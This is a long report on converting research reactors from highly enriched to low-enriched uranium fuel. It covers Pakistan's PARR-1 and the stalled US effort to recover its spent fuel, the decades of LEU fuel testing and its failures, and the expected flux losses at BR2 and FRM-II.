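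Pakistan's reactor, PARR-1, is at a research institute near Islamabad. It first sustained a chain reaction in 1965 and reached its full power of 5 megawatts in June 1966. *Performance Evaluation of Converted and Upgraded PARR-1* (Pervez and Iqbal, 1998) describes the original fuel as 93% enriched, slightly above the figure in the contract.

By the 1980s Pakistan could not expect more American HEU. It had stayed out of the NPT and was enriching uranium for weapons in a plant closed to inspectors, and the 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act barred exports to countries in that position. The replacement LEU reportedly came from China, which, like Argentina, was not a traditional Western supplier.

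The operators of PARR-1 converted the reactor in October 1991 and raised its power to 9 megawatts and then to 10. The October date comes from Pervez and Iqbal, who worked at the reactor; other accounts give 1990 or 1992. The operators assembled the final core from 27 standard and five control fuel elements, with a gap in the middle where neutrons collect. The flux of slow neutrons there is about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> per square centimetre per second, five times the average for the core.

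The new fuel worked well. *Performance of PARR-1 with LEU Fuel* (Pervez, Latif and colleagues, 2004) reported that the reactor had run on it for about 10,000 hours in 12 years, and that the used fuel had reached an average burnup of 42% without leaking. Pakistan used the reactor mainly to make isotopes and run neutron-beam experiments.

They also mentioned that the operators had finished studying how to run the reactor on a mixture of LEU and the less-used HEU elements. This may have given Pakistan a practical reason to keep the old fuel, although nobody seems to have raised it in the later dispute with Washington. Using the mixture would have partly undone the conversion.

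### How much HEU Pakistan has left

American officials never published how much spent fuel they wanted back. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *U.S. attempts to remove spent research reactor fuel from Pakistan* (2010) estimated that the reactor had produced a few tens of kilograms, several times the 5.8 kg in the 1962 contract. GAO's 1982 table shows no deliveries beyond that contracted amount.

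The reactor's running time suggests that GAO's figure is too low. If PARR-1 ran for as many hours a year on HEU as it later did on LEU, it would have consumed about 5 kg of uranium-235 between 1966 and 1991, which is all that the first shipment contained. But a reactor stops running long before it has used up all its uranium-235. The panel also gives the size of a normal core as 6.5 to 7.5 kg, more than the whole shipment. Pakistan therefore probably received more American uranium. It may have come through a fuel factory in Europe, in which case GAO's table would list it under the factory's country.

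At a burnup of 35–50%, the reactor would have needed 10 to 15 kg of uranium-235 in total, and the spent fuel would still contain 5 to 10 kg. These figures are rough because nobody has published how many hours the reactor ran on HEU. They are consistent with the low end of the panel's range and well short of a significant quantity.

### "Plainly refused"

Pakistan agreed in principle in 2007 to let the United States remove the fuel. In May 2009 the Boston Globe revealed the effort, citing two American officials. Lewis (2010) recalls in *Pakistan HEU Repatriation* that the Nation, a Pakistani newspaper, responded with an angry editorial about "nuclear surrender".

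On 27 May the American ambassador, Anne Patterson, sent Washington a secret cable saying that Pakistan was stalling. A group of officials from several Pakistani agencies had decided to cancel a visit by the American experts who were to plan the removal. The officials blamed "sensational" coverage of Pakistan's nuclear weapons in the local and international press. One senior official warned that if news of the operation got out, the press would portray it as the United States taking those weapons. Patterson concluded that progress would have to wait for a better political climate.

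The climate worsened in late November 2010, when the New York Times published the contents of the cable, which WikiLeaks had obtained along with some 250,000 others. NDTV reprinted the article as *Nuclear fuel memos expose wary dance with Pakistan* (2010). Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that it had "plainly refused" the American suggestion and that no one could touch the country's nuclear facilities, as AFP's *Pakistan defends nuclear policy after US leaks* (2010) reported.

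The ministry's statement describes a plain refusal, while the cable describes an agreement in 2007 followed by two years of delay. Patterson had little reason to invent the agreement in a secret cable to her own government, but the ministry was answering a hostile press at home and had good reason to leave it out.

The two governments also disagreed over who owned the fuel. The New York Times reported that the United States had kept the right to have the spent fuel returned. The 1962 contract has no such clause, and it transferred ownership to Pakistan as soon as the shipment left American jurisdiction. If the right existed, it must have come from another agreement, such as the 1959 one between the United States and the IAEA that governed the sale, and Washington had no way to enforce it.

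How much the refusal matters depends on the threat. Pakistan had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then and made its own HEU, so a few kilograms of old reactor fuel added almost nothing to its arsenal. An NNSA spokesman pointed out that the fuel was under IAEA safeguards and had never been part of the weapons programme. Patterson was worried about insiders, and wrote in a February 2009 cable that an employee might gradually smuggle out enough material for a weapon, the way the worker at Podolsk had stolen his 1.5 kg. But an insider in Pakistan would have had larger and fresher stocks to steal from than the pond at PARR-1.

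Lewis, an arms control specialist, thought the American effort understandable but potentially harmful. Pakistan saw India as the main threat to its nuclear stockpile, while the United States worried about militants and disloyal officers. The arrival of an American team to remove uranium would have inflamed the press further and could have damaged cooperation on securing much larger stocks. The cable supports his concern, since Patterson reported that the publicity had begun to hamper that wider work.

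The fuel was still in Pakistan in late 2010. No public report since then describes its removal, and American officials usually announce such shipments once they are complete, so it is probably still there.

### Why conversion was easier than recovery

Both reactors needed new fuel, and conversion was a way to get it that let Iran's reactor keep running and Pakistan's keep running at twice the power. Returning spent fuel would have given the operators little except space in the storage pond. Owners could also buy LEU from any country willing to sell it, including those on poor terms with Washington, but American policy on spent fuel centered on returning it to the United States.

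The United States had no embassy in Tehran and was threatening Iran with sanctions, while Pakistan was an ally that received American aid. Neither country gave up the fuel, so better relations with Washington would not have been enough to recover it. Both governments could have done without the fuel, since they could enrich uranium themselves. As in South Africa, they objected largely to being seen to hand over nuclear material under American pressure. Each country also has a Chinese miniature reactor that uses HEU, so returning the American fuel would not have removed all of its imported HEU.

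The best time to ask for the fuel back was probably when it came out of the reactors, in the early 1990s. But by then the United States had let its earlier take-back policy lapse, and it did not make a new general offer until 1996. Pakistan agreed in 2007 to return its fuel, which had been out of use for about 15 years. By the time American officials tried to act on the agreement, the Pakistani press was treating the fuel as part of the country's nuclear deterrent.

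## Laboratory tests: making low-enriched fuel that works

Iran and Pakistan could convert their reactors around 1990 because manufacturers had learned to fit much more uranium into a fuel element. The fuels of that time were good enough for most research reactors, but not for about 25 high-performance reactors in the United States, Europe and Russia, which get the most neutrons out of the smallest cores. Engineers have been working on fuel for those reactors since the 1990s, and in spring 2026 a Belgian reactor was waiting for permission to run on one of the fuels they developed.

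### Five times the uranium in the same plate

A fuel plate containing 100 grams of 93% enriched uranium holds 93 grams of uranium-235. At 19.75% enrichment, the plate needs 93 ÷ 0.1975 = 471 grams of uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235, or 4.7 times as much uranium. Von Hippel estimates that the plate also needs 10–15% more uranium-235 to offset the neutrons that the added uranium-238 absorbs, for a total of 520 to 540 grams of uranium. This disadvantage shrinks as the fuel burns, because some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium that also splits.

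The National Academies give a higher range, 5.6 to 9.4 kg of LEU for each kilogram of HEU, because they include other factors that increase the amount needed. Some of the new fuels contain molybdenum, which captures ten times as many slow neutrons as aluminium. Some operators also plan to raise their reactor's power after conversion to recover lost neutron flux, which uses up uranium-235 faster.

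All this uranium has to fit into a plate of the same size. Cooling water flows through narrow channels between the plates, and each reactor's safety case relies on long experience with channels of the existing width. A bigger core would also disturb the beam tubes and experiments around it. Designers therefore have to raise the uranium density, the grams of uranium in each cubic centimetre of the fuel layer inside the plate.

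Pure uranium metal, at almost 19 grams per cubic centimetre, is more than dense enough, but it swells too quickly as gases from the splitting atoms collect inside it. Most plates instead contain grains of a uranium compound scattered through aluminium, which is called dispersion fuel. Its uranium density is the density of uranium in the grains multiplied by the share of the fuel layer that they fill. That share cannot go much above 50–55%, because the plates become hard to roll, the factory rejects more of them, and too little aluminium is left to strengthen the layer and carry away heat. To get more uranium into a plate, a designer can choose a denser compound, make the fuel layer thicker and its aluminium cladding thinner, or replace the grains with a solid sheet.

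| Fuel layer | Uranium density (g/cm³) | Densest HEU fuel it could replace (g/cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium aluminide grains | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Uranium oxide grains | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Uranium silicide grains | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Uranium silicide grains, packed more tightly | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Uranium-molybdenum grains | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Solid uranium-molybdenum foil | 15.5 | 2.9 |

The last column is the density divided by 5.3, the middle of von Hippel's range. It is a rough guide because it assumes that the fuel layer's thickness stays the same. HEU fuels generally had densities of 0.5 to 1.7 grams per cubic centimetre, so uranium-molybdenum grains are not quite dense enough to replace the densest of them, and only the foil could replace fuels across the whole range. The National Academies used more detailed methods and reached a similar result, putting the minimum density for most of the American high-performance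 reactors at about 9 grams per cubic centimetre.

The designers of Germany's FRM-II combined weapon-grade uranium with silicide fuel at 3 grams per cubic centimetre. RERTR, the American conversion programme, had developed this type of fuel so that reactors could stop using HEU. By the same arithmetic, an LEU version of FRM-II's fuel would need about 16 grams, slightly more than even the foil provides. Von Hippel therefore wrote in 2004 that FRM-II could not convert without changing the shape of its fuel. By 2016 the National Academies thought that the reactor could convert using foil, and its operators were looking for room for more fuel.

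### How engineers test a fuel

Each irradiation test aims for a target, usually the highest power and burnup the fuel would reach in the reactor it is meant for. Engineers calculate how the test plates will behave, and the authority responsible for the test reactor's safety reviews the calculation while a manufacturer makes the plates. The plates then spend six months to a year in the test reactor, and often longer. They come out intensely radioactive, so they cool for another six to nine months before technicians examine them by remote control in a shielded room called a hot cell. The first results take another six to nine months. The National Academies estimate that a single test takes two to four years in total, and a regulator may need another one to three years once testing is complete. More money would not shorten the irradiation or the cooling much.

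Test space is also scarce. Much of the work takes place in the Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) in Idaho and the BR2 reactor at Mol in Belgium, which themselves need the new fuels before they can convert to low-enriched uranium.

The difficulty of a test depends mainly on burnup and heat flux, the watts passing through each square centimetre of plate. *Qualification of advanced LEU fuels for high-power research reactor conversion designs* (Holmström, 2025) explains that engineers usually begin with miniature plates and then move to full-size ones, first at 250–350 watts and 40–50% burnup, which is typical of low- and medium-power reactors. Tests for high-power reactors need more than 500 watts and more than 70% burnup. Curved plates and complete fuel elements come last. This gradual approach limits how much radioactive material could escape if a plate broke.

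In the hot cell, technicians first measure the plate's thickness and the depth of corrosion, and use gamma rays from caesium-137 to work out how much uranium has split at each point. Then they cut the plate up and study the grains under a microscope.

All fuel swells because the fragments of split uranium atoms, some of which are gases, take up more room than the original atoms. Slow, even swelling is acceptable if engineers can predict it. A sudden local bulge is dangerous because it narrows the water channel beside a part of the plate that is still producing heat. The plate may then overheat, break and contaminate the reactor. Engineers call large bulges "pillowing" and small ones "blisters". The burnup at which either appears limits how long the fuel can stay in the core.

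### From aluminide to silicide

When RERTR began in 1978, reactors ran on three main types of HEU fuel. American laboratories had developed two of them, aluminide and oxide grains, in the 1960s for ATR and for the High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR) at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. TRIGA reactors used the third, a uranium-zirconium hydride. RERTR's engineers first tried to pack more uranium into these fuels. They qualified aluminide at 2.3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, up from 1.7, and oxide at 3.2, up from 1.3. TRIGA fuel went from 0.5 to 3.7, partly through work its manufacturer had begun before the programme.

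Uranium silicide was the programme's main success. At 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre, the grains fill only about 42% of the layer, well within what factories can manage. The NRC approved the fuel for American reactors, and operators in France, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and Poland later converted their reactors to it. Von Hippel writes that by about 1990 most of the foreign reactors that the United States supplied could be converted.

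Most Soviet-supplied reactors abroad needed a smaller increase in uranium, because replacing their 36% fuel with 19.75% fuel takes only 1.8 times as much. Russian engineers achieved this with uranium dioxide grains at 2.5 to 3 grams per cubic centimetre. The National Research Council's *Progress, Challenges, and Opportunities for Converting U.S. and Russian Research Reactors* (2012), a report on a joint workshop, notes that the Russian factory could use its existing equipment. The factory makes fuel by extrusion, squeezing the material through a die to form tubes, which generally gives a lower density than the rolling used in the West.

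Around 1990 the American programme, like the Soviet one, ran short of money and stopped developing denser fuels. Most of the reactors on RERTR's original list could already convert to silicide fuel, which may have made converting the rest seem less urgent. The American work resumed only in 1996, when the Department of Energy began funding it again. That year the State Department also gave $1.5 million to support Russian institutes working on LEU fuel.

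### Uranium-molybdenum and the failures of 2003

Uranium metal swells much less when it contains some molybdenum, which keeps the uranium in a crystal form that resists radiation. More molybdenum makes the alloy more stable but absorbs more neutrons. Developers settled on 7% or 9% molybdenum for grains and 10% for foil. They preferred the alloy to silicide partly because the French company that reprocessed much of Europe's spent fuel was reluctant to take silicide, since the silicon turns into a gel when the fuel is dissolved.

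The early tests went well. Argonne National Laboratory irradiated miniature plates in ATR to 80% burnup. In an experiment called IRIS-1, the French atomic energy commission irradiated full-size plates to roughly 60% burnup, or 4.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions per cubic centimetre of fuel, and the plates thickened by only about 70 micrometres. RERTR expected to have the fuel on the market around the end of 2006.

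In 2003 full-size plates failed in two more tests, IRIS-2 in France and FUTURE in Belgium. They pillowed before reaching 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, about a third of the way to full burnup. In early 2004 French, Russian and American researchers all released results showing cracking and swelling above 30–40% burnup.

The alloy itself had held up, but its grains reacted with the aluminium and formed a layer of reaction product where the two touched. Large voids opened up, and the fuel layer became too weak to hold the plate flat.

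These failures also changed how engineers understood the earlier successes. When Argonne's researchers re-examined some of their miniature plates, they found the same reaction at an early stage. Those plates had been too small to pillow. IRIS-1, the most encouraging full-size test, had run at 12 kilowatts per cubic centimetre of fuel, well below what the high-performance reactors needed. IRIS-2 had run at 20 and FUTURE at 30. The makers of the IRIS-1 fuel had used powder ground from solid alloy, which was all they could get at the time, and its jagged grains helped the layer hold together. But the alloy is too ductile to grind on an industrial scale, so factories would have to use the smooth, round grains that failed in 2003.

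### Silicon, coatings and another kind of swelling

Researchers tried two ways to stop the alloy from reacting with the aluminium. One was to mix silicon into the aluminium, which slows the reaction. Plates with 2% silicon did well in IRIS-3, and a Belgian test called E-FUTURE used 4% and 6%. The other way was to coat each grain of alloy with silicon or zirconium nitride to separate it from the aluminium. In the SELENIUM test, coated grains reached about 60% burnup without trouble.

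Beyond that point, between 4.7 and 5.0 × 10<sup>21</sup>, all these plates began to swell rapidly. The National Research Council reported that American and European engineers also saw small blisters on plates at about 500 watts per square centimetre and more than 70% burnup. To cover the main European reactors with a safety margin, the fuel has to survive 6.8 × 10<sup>21</sup>, or about 90% burnup.

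This time the reaction with aluminium was not the cause, since grains coated with zirconium nitride behaved the same way with hardly any reaction layer. The leading explanation in 2016 was that irradiation rearranged the crystals inside the grains, which made the grains swell faster. Heating the powder beforehand produces larger and more uniform crystals, which should delay the rearrangement.

By 2025 developers had settled on heat-treated grains with a zirconium nitride coating about one micrometre thick, dispersed in plain aluminium. Holmström reported that a full-size test of this design, E-FUTURE-III, would begin in mid-2025. But CORDIS's *EUropean QUalification Approach for Low EnrIched Fuel sYstems*, a progress report in the European Union's research database, shows that the plates were unfinished at the end of September. Nobody had yet tested all the remedies together in full-size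 plates, more than 20 years after the original failures.

Europe's reactor operators have meanwhile returned to silicide. In 2015 their joint programme began studying how to pack the grains more tightly, up to 5.6 grams per cubic centimetre, and make the fuel layer thicker. Holmström now says uranium-molybdenum grains are no longer a primary choice for Europe's high-power reactors.

### Solid foil

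A solid sheet of the alloy avoids most of these problems because the sheet contains no aluminium for the alloy to react with. It also holds about twice as much uranium as the grains can. American engineers first proposed it in the early 2000s, and after the failures of 2003 it became the backup for reactors that had been due to use grains.

In the first miniature plates, the aluminium cladding often peeled away from the foil. Engineers solved this by putting a thin layer of zirconium between the two, and plates made this way have survived very high burnup. In 2012 the National Research Council warned that swelling might still separate the foil from its cladding and so limit the foil's life. In 2016, however, the National Academies were confident that the foil could qualify for use up to 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions per cubic centimetre, which is about as much as LEU can undergo.

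The fuel is harder to make than any earlier research reactor fuel. Workers cover a cast block of alloy with zirconium, weld it into a steel can and roll it hot. They take out the sheet, roll it cold into foil of the final thickness, cut it to size, enclose it in aluminium and bond the layers under heat and high pressure. The density of the alloy is fixed, so designers can vary the amount of uranium only by changing the foil's thickness. Calculations for the University of Missouri's reactor, for example, led to a fuel element with foils of four thicknesses, from 0.23 to 0.43 millimetres, because foil of a single thickness would have produced too much heat in some places.

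The United States originally chose foil for all its high-performance reactors, partly so that the reactors could share the cost of a production line. HFIR was a difficult case because its plates are curved, the fuel layer varies in thickness across each plate, and some plates contain a neutron absorber. Wilson, Bojanowski and colleagues (2024), at Argonne, report that HFIR is now pursuing silicide at 4.8 to 5.3 grams per cubic centimetre instead. The National Academies had estimated that at 4.8 grams HFIR would need uranium enriched to 35–40%. To use 19.75% enriched uranium without losing performance, its core would have to hold well over one and a half times as much silicide as the Academies assumed.

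HFIR's change of fuel could also make the foil more expensive for the other reactors. HFIR accounted for about a third of the fuel that BWXT, the American manufacturer, was making for these reactors. In 2014 BWXT estimated that foil elements for HFIR would cost 81% more to make than HEU elements, while those for the other reactors would cost between 5% less and 28% more. The estimates left out the cost of casting the alloy, shipping and waste. They also assumed that the factory would reject no more foil plates than HEU plates, which nobody had shown.

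### Forecasts and results

| Forecast made | Fuel | Expected date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2004 | Uranium-molybdenum grains | On sale around the end of 2006 | Plates failed in 2003 |
| 2004 | Uranium-molybdenum grains | On sale in 2010 at the earliest | Still in testing in 2025 |
| 2004 | Foil | On sale by about 2012 | Still in testing in 2025 |
| 2009 | Uranium-molybdenum grains | Qualified by 2010 | Missed |
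| 2009 | Foil | Qualified by 2011 | Missed |
| 2016 | Silicide at 5.8 g/cm³ | Available in 5–10 years | Complete elements tested at 5.3 g/cm³ by 2026 |
| 2016 | Foil | American reactors converted by 2029, HFIR by 2032 | HFIR has switched to silicide |

Forecasts made up to 2009 depended on the next round of tests succeeding. The targets set in 2009, which the National Academies quote, were only one or two years away. A single test takes at least two years, so those targets left no time to recover from a failure. The 2016 forecasts allowed much more time, and the one for silicide has proved about right.

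The funding gap of the early 1990s explains only part of the delay. Without it, researchers might have discovered the reaction with aluminium about six years earlier, but they have spent more than 20 years on the problems that followed. Funding was also limited in those years. In 2004 the Department of Energy planned to spend about $26 million on developing foil over the nine years to 2012, less than $3 million a year.

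By 2016 the wait for a suitable low-enriched fuel looked so long that the National Academies suggested using ordinary silicide fuel in the meantime, with 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter and an enrichment between about 25% and 45%. Nearly all the high-performance reactors could use it, probably within five years. Over the following 17 years, this would avoid the use of more than three tonnes of weapon-grade uranium. The fuel would still be HEU, but by the National Academies' rough measure, cutting enrichment from 93% to 45% brings a little over half the security benefit of cutting it to 20%.

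The enrichments in that proposal were approximate. The National Academies had no separate calculation for BR2, so they used another reactor's figure, about 27% with ordinary silicide fuel. At a density of 5.3 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter, the figure would be about 24%, but BR2's operator now plans to use LEU, which is enriched to less than 20%, at that density. Either the new plates have a thicker fuel layer or the estimate was too high.

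### Where the fuels stand in 2026

Silicide at 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre remains the densest fuel that is fully qualified and on general sale, and only for low- and medium-power reactors. Holmström points out that it still needs testing under high-power conditions.

Denser silicide has come furthest at BR2. The French manufacturer Framatome delivered three complete elements at 5.3 grams in April 2025 and reports that they went through a normal series of operating cycles with no defects. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026) mentions a test of three LEU elements in 2023, which may have been an earlier set. SCK CEN, the research centre that runs BR2, inspects each test element after every cycle, and its *BR2 uses low-enriched uranium as fuel* describes those in earlier tests as undamaged. Framatome and SCK CEN both want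 the fuel to succeed, so the Belgian regulator's review will be an important check. SCK CEN submitted its safety case in April 2026, according to Dalton's *SCK CEN Submits Safety Dossier For New Fuel At Belgium’s BR2* (2026).

The Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble has instead chosen silicide at 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter for its high-flux reactor, with a thicker fuel layer and thinner cladding. The National Academies also estimated an enrichment of about 27% for this reactor, so with LEU the fuel layer would need to be roughly a third thicker to hold the same amount of uranium-235.

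Europe is also pursuing foil, mainly for FRM-II. Its first foil test, in BR2, had finished successfully by September 2025, but the plates still have to be examined in the hot cell. World Nuclear News' *EU project seeks to develop new research reactor fuel* describes a further €12.8 million project for FRM-II and the Jules Horowitz reactor, which France expects to start up in the 2030s. The project runs to 2028 and will test larger assemblies of both foil and silicide.

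The American programme is behind its 2015 schedule, which called for testing complete foil elements between 2022 and 2024. Argonne had finished preliminary designs for these elements by autumn 2024. The agenda for a June 2025 American Nuclear Society meeting listed talks on testing elements in ATR and on a proposed low-power test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which suggests that much of this testing was still to come. NNSA has sent the NRC a preliminary report on the foil's performance, and MIT has submitted a preliminary safety analysis, according to Nuclear Engineering International. MIT will write the final version after it receives the NRC's comments and more test results. Congress gave the high-performance reactor programme more money for 2026 than the administration had requested, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

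South Korea may have the easiest use for uranium-molybdenum grains, because its new Kijang reactor will run at only 15 megawatts. Its designers chose grains at 8 grams per cubic centimetre for most of the plates, with 5% silicon in the aluminium. Early samples swelled by only 70–80 micrometres at 60–65% burnup, much like the successful French plates. When the National Academies reviewed the work in 2016, two full-size assemblies were due to go into ATR that year. Kijang was due to start in 2018 but missed that date. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute also produces much of the round-grained powder that American and European researchers have used.

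Russia chose a less ambitious version, with about 5.4 grams per cubic centimetre and no coating on the grains, to keep the price down. It planned to finish testing in 2016, have the examination results in 2018 and sell the fuel mainly abroad. This density would suit many Russian-designed reactors but not six high-temperature ones in Russia, which need their own fuel. Von Hippel explains that uranium-molybdenum swells more as it gets hotter. Two of these reactors use water at about 280°C, and by 2004 researchers had tested the alloy only up to 180°C.

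### Who can make the fuel

Few factories can produce the denser fuels. Framatome's CERCA subsidiary has made silicide since the 1980s and has developed its own way of making foil plates. BWXT makes the American foil, and a plant in Novosibirsk makes the Russian fuel. Several other countries, including Argentina, China and Indonesia, have made less dense LEU fuels.

Framatome says it is preparing to produce BR2's fuel on an industrial scale. World Nuclear News' *Framatome to supply low-enriched fuel for Belgium's BR2 research reactor* quotes the reactor's director as saying that the centre can consider the company a qualified supplier. Three faultless elements are good evidence that the factory can make the fuel, but they give little idea of how many plates it will reject when it makes hundreds. The ILL is supplying 35 kg of LEU metal for a larger production trial to find the rejection rate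 for its own design.

Manufacturers also need a supply of uranium enriched to 19.75%. In 2015 an American official expected that the surplus HEU then set aside to make it would run out around 2025, or around 2033 if the government released more. Converted reactors need about five times as much uranium as before, and they now have to share the supply with the developers of small power reactors.

### From test plates to a full core

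Irradiation tests can establish whether a plate stays intact at a given power and burnup, but they show much less about how a reactor will perform on the new fuel. In a test, a few LEU plates or elements sit among dozens of HEU ones, and most of the neutrons that reach them come from the surrounding HEU fuel. The operator therefore has to calculate how a full LEU core will behave, including how strongly the control rods will act, where the hottest points will be and how many neutrons will reach each experiment.

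These calculations are usually good, because engineers have refined them on many earlier conversions. But the high-performance reactors run closer to their cooling limits and have less room for error. Only measurements in the reactor can confirm the neutron flux at each beam tube, and the operator must run a core until it needs refuelling to learn how long it lasts. The first results may not be typical, because operators often replace the fuel a few elements at a time, so the core contains both HEU and LEU during the change.

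## Operating results: what reactors lose or gain by converting

An operator who converts a reactor needs to know how many neutrons will reach the experiments, how long each load of fuel will last and what a year's fuel will cost. Many converted reactors have done well on these measures, but their owners often renovated them at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the fuel contributed. The high-performance reactors have not converted yet, but calculations for three of them suggest they would lose around a tenth of their neutron flux at the same power.

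### Why the flux falls

A simple calculation gives a loss of about that size. A reactor's power depends on how many uranium-235 nuclei split each second, which is roughly proportional to the amount of uranium-235 in the core multiplied by the flux of slow neutrons there. An LEU core needs 10–15% more uranium-235 than an HEU core, so at the same power the flux inside the fuel is 9–13% lower. Outside the fuel, where beam tubes begin and many samples sit, the loss can be larger or smaller.

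The extra uranium-235 also makes the core last longer. If the cooling system can remove the added heat, an operator can raise the power to regain flux, though this uses up some of the added core life.

American export law allows for some loss of reactor performance from conversion. *Petition of Alan J. Kuperman for Leave to Intervene* (Kuperman 2021) quotes the NRC's rule, under which a reactor "can" use LEU only if the fuel permits "the large majority" of current and planned experiments and isotope production, without a large percentage increase in the total cost of running the reactor. Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, drafted the underlying 1992 law as a congressional staffer and has opposed several HEU exports since.

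### Conversions that came with an upgrade

Pakistan's PARR-1 doubled its power when it converted. Its flux rose as a result, but it would have risen with HEU too.

The same problem affects VVR-K, a reactor in Almaty, Kazakhstan, that converted in 2017. The Times of Central Asia's *US helps Kazakhstan research institute remove all of its highly enriched uranium* (2017) reports that NNSA and the institute that runs the reactor developed a denser LEU fuel assembly, which made the reactor more capable than it had been on HEU, but the article gives no flux measurements. Argonne National Laboratory's *Into Kazakhstan to convert a reactor* describes how the laboratory's engineers first ask a reactor's users what they do with it, how often they change the fuel and how hot it runs, and then design a new core around the answers. Because the fuel design at VVR-K changed considerably, a fair test of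 LEU would compare the new core with an equally modern HEU core, which nobody had a reason to build.

Kazakhstan's IVG.1M, at Kurchatov, started in 1975 as a gas-cooled reactor for testing fuel, and engineers had rebuilt it with water cooling by 1992. Nuclear Engineering International reports that operators tested two channels of LEU fuel there between 2017 and October 2019. The tests included 49 start-ups and ended when the reactor had produced 1,080 megawatt-hours of heat, which a 10-megawatt reactor produces in four and a half days at full power. The tests are therefore decent evidence that the fuel survives repeated starting and stopping, but little evidence of how it performs at high burnup.

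Operators loaded the first channel of the LEU core in March 2022, began raising power that November, and later returned the reactor to regular service. Officials said the project had also considerably improved the reactor, its auxiliary systems and the surrounding site, which again makes it difficult to separate the effect of the fuel from that of the renovation.

The Kyoto University Critical Assembly in Japan runs at almost no power, so its fuel hardly burns and needs little cooling. It is valuable because physicists can try many different core arrangements. One of its three cores received silicide fuel in 2024. The other two needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel. A Korean institute made the powder, and Framatome pressed it and sealed it in aluminium, producing hundreds of pieces. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan*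 (2025) says that this fuel maintains performance and widens the range of possible experiments. That was still a prediction at the time, because the facility had been shut since 2021 and needed the Japanese regulator's approval to restart.

Kuperman cites a survey in which operators of converted reactors "overwhelmingly perceived any negative impacts to be outweighed by positive ones". Their answers presumably reflect all the changes made during conversion, including any new equipment.

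### The reactors that have not converted

*Facts on research and implication of the conversion*, a page by the operator of Germany's FRM II reactor, lists eight high-performance reactors outside Russia that still ran on 93% enriched fuel in 2026: five in the United States and one each in Germany, France and Belgium. It adds that no reactor of this kind has converted.

That is partly a matter of definition. The list includes MIT's 6-megawatt reactor but not the 45-megawatt High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands, which the National Academies left out of their review of high-performance reactors because it had already converted. Petten began converting in 2006, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *RERTR program reduces use of enriched uranium in research reactors worldwide* (2006). The eight reactors on the list are largely those that could not use the LEU fuels of the time, so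 the success of earlier conversions is a poor guide to how these eight will perform.

### BR2: a flexible core

BR2 at Mol, Belgium, has 79 channels in a small block of beryllium, in a twisted arrangement that leaves each channel accessible from above. Each channel can hold fuel, a control rod or an experiment, and operators can rearrange the core between the reactor's seven 30-day cycles a year. Its engineers therefore had to show that LEU is safe across many layouts.

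Dionne, Olson and colleagues (2012), in *Steady-State Safety Basis and Performance Evaluation of the BR2 Core*, calculated what would happen to a typical layout at an unchanged 59 megawatts:

| Use of the position | Slow-neutron flux | Fast-neutron flux |
|---|---|---|
| Iridium-192 | −14% | −7% |
| Molybdenum-99 | −13% | −12% |
| Silicon for electronics | −6% | −4% |
| Other isotopes | −10% | No change |

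The core would run for 34 days per cycle on LEU, compared with 26 on HEU. If operators load the same number of new elements each cycle, an LEU element could cost about 30% more than an HEU one without raising the annual fuel bill.

BR2 could also give up some of that longer core life for more flux. Raising the power from 59 to about 69 megawatts would restore the flux at the worst-affected position to its old level and raise it above the old level at the others. The core would then last about 29 days, still longer than with HEU. This layout would reach BR2's heat-flux limit at 82 megawatts with LEU, compared with 88 with HEU, so the increase would stay within the limit, but with less margin than before. The control rods would also have less in reserve, but still more than the rules require.

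These figures are for uranium-molybdenum grains, and SCK CEN has since chosen silicide, so they are only a rough guide to what BR2 will lose. Lin, Rykhlevskii and colleagues report in *BR2 fuel element hydraulic analyses for reactor conversion* that the new fuel required small changes to the fuel element's shape. Redesign was part of the plan from early on. In *LEU Fuel Cycle Analyses for the Belgian BR2 Research Reactor*, Deen and Snelgrove studied two LEU designs with 20% more uranium-235 and a fuel layer 51% larger in volume.

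In 2023 SCK CEN aimed to convert BR2 in 2026. *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026) reports that SCK CEN now hopes for the regulator's approval in 2027 and would start converting soon afterwards. BR2 will probably still be the first of the eight to convert. Safety reviews are under way to extend its operation to 2036, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so it may run on LEU for only about nine years.

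### FRM-II: a new reactor built for HEU

The Technical University of Munich's reactor, FRM-II, started up in 2004, a quarter of a century after the American conversion programme began. Its tiny core produces a maximum flux of 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> slow neutrons per square centimetre per second at 20 megawatts. The American reactor NBSR, in Maryland, produces half that flux at the same power.

The United States objected to FRM-II, a new German reactor that used weapon-grade fuel, and refused to supply the fuel. According to Kuperman, the fuel was made partly from American HEU already in Europe, left over when the German power reactor THTR closed early. Russia was another source. Von Hippel says it shipped 400 kg for a German reactor in 2001, presumably FRM-II, which would last about ten years at five cores a year. The American refusal made the fuel harder to get but did not stop the project.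 In 1995 the United States had dropped its own plan for a new HEU reactor, the Advanced Neutron Source, citing proliferation concerns about the fuel.

FRM II's 2003 licence required it to convert to fuel enriched below 50% by the end of 2010 if a suitable fuel was available. None was, and the reactor continued to use HEU, which led to a legal dispute over whether it could still operate. FRM II's *The way to conversion* lists a June 2024 ruling in the reactor's favour and a final ruling in August 2025 that confirmed it.

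The university that operates FRM II will not change the outer dimensions of the fuel element, because that would require costly work in the reactor pool. It also plans to keep the power at 20 megawatts. Within those limits, only uranium-molybdenum foil holds enough uranium. *A Low-Enriched Uranium (LEU) option for the conversion of FRM II* (Bergeron, Bonete-Wiese and colleagues, 2023) showed by calculation that a foil core was possible, and the university chose foil the same year.

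FRM II says the flux will fall by no more than 10%, averaged over all the scientific instruments. It also calls this limit a precondition for converting, so the figure is as much a design target as a forecast. Some instruments could lose more than 10%, as the range at BR2 suggests.

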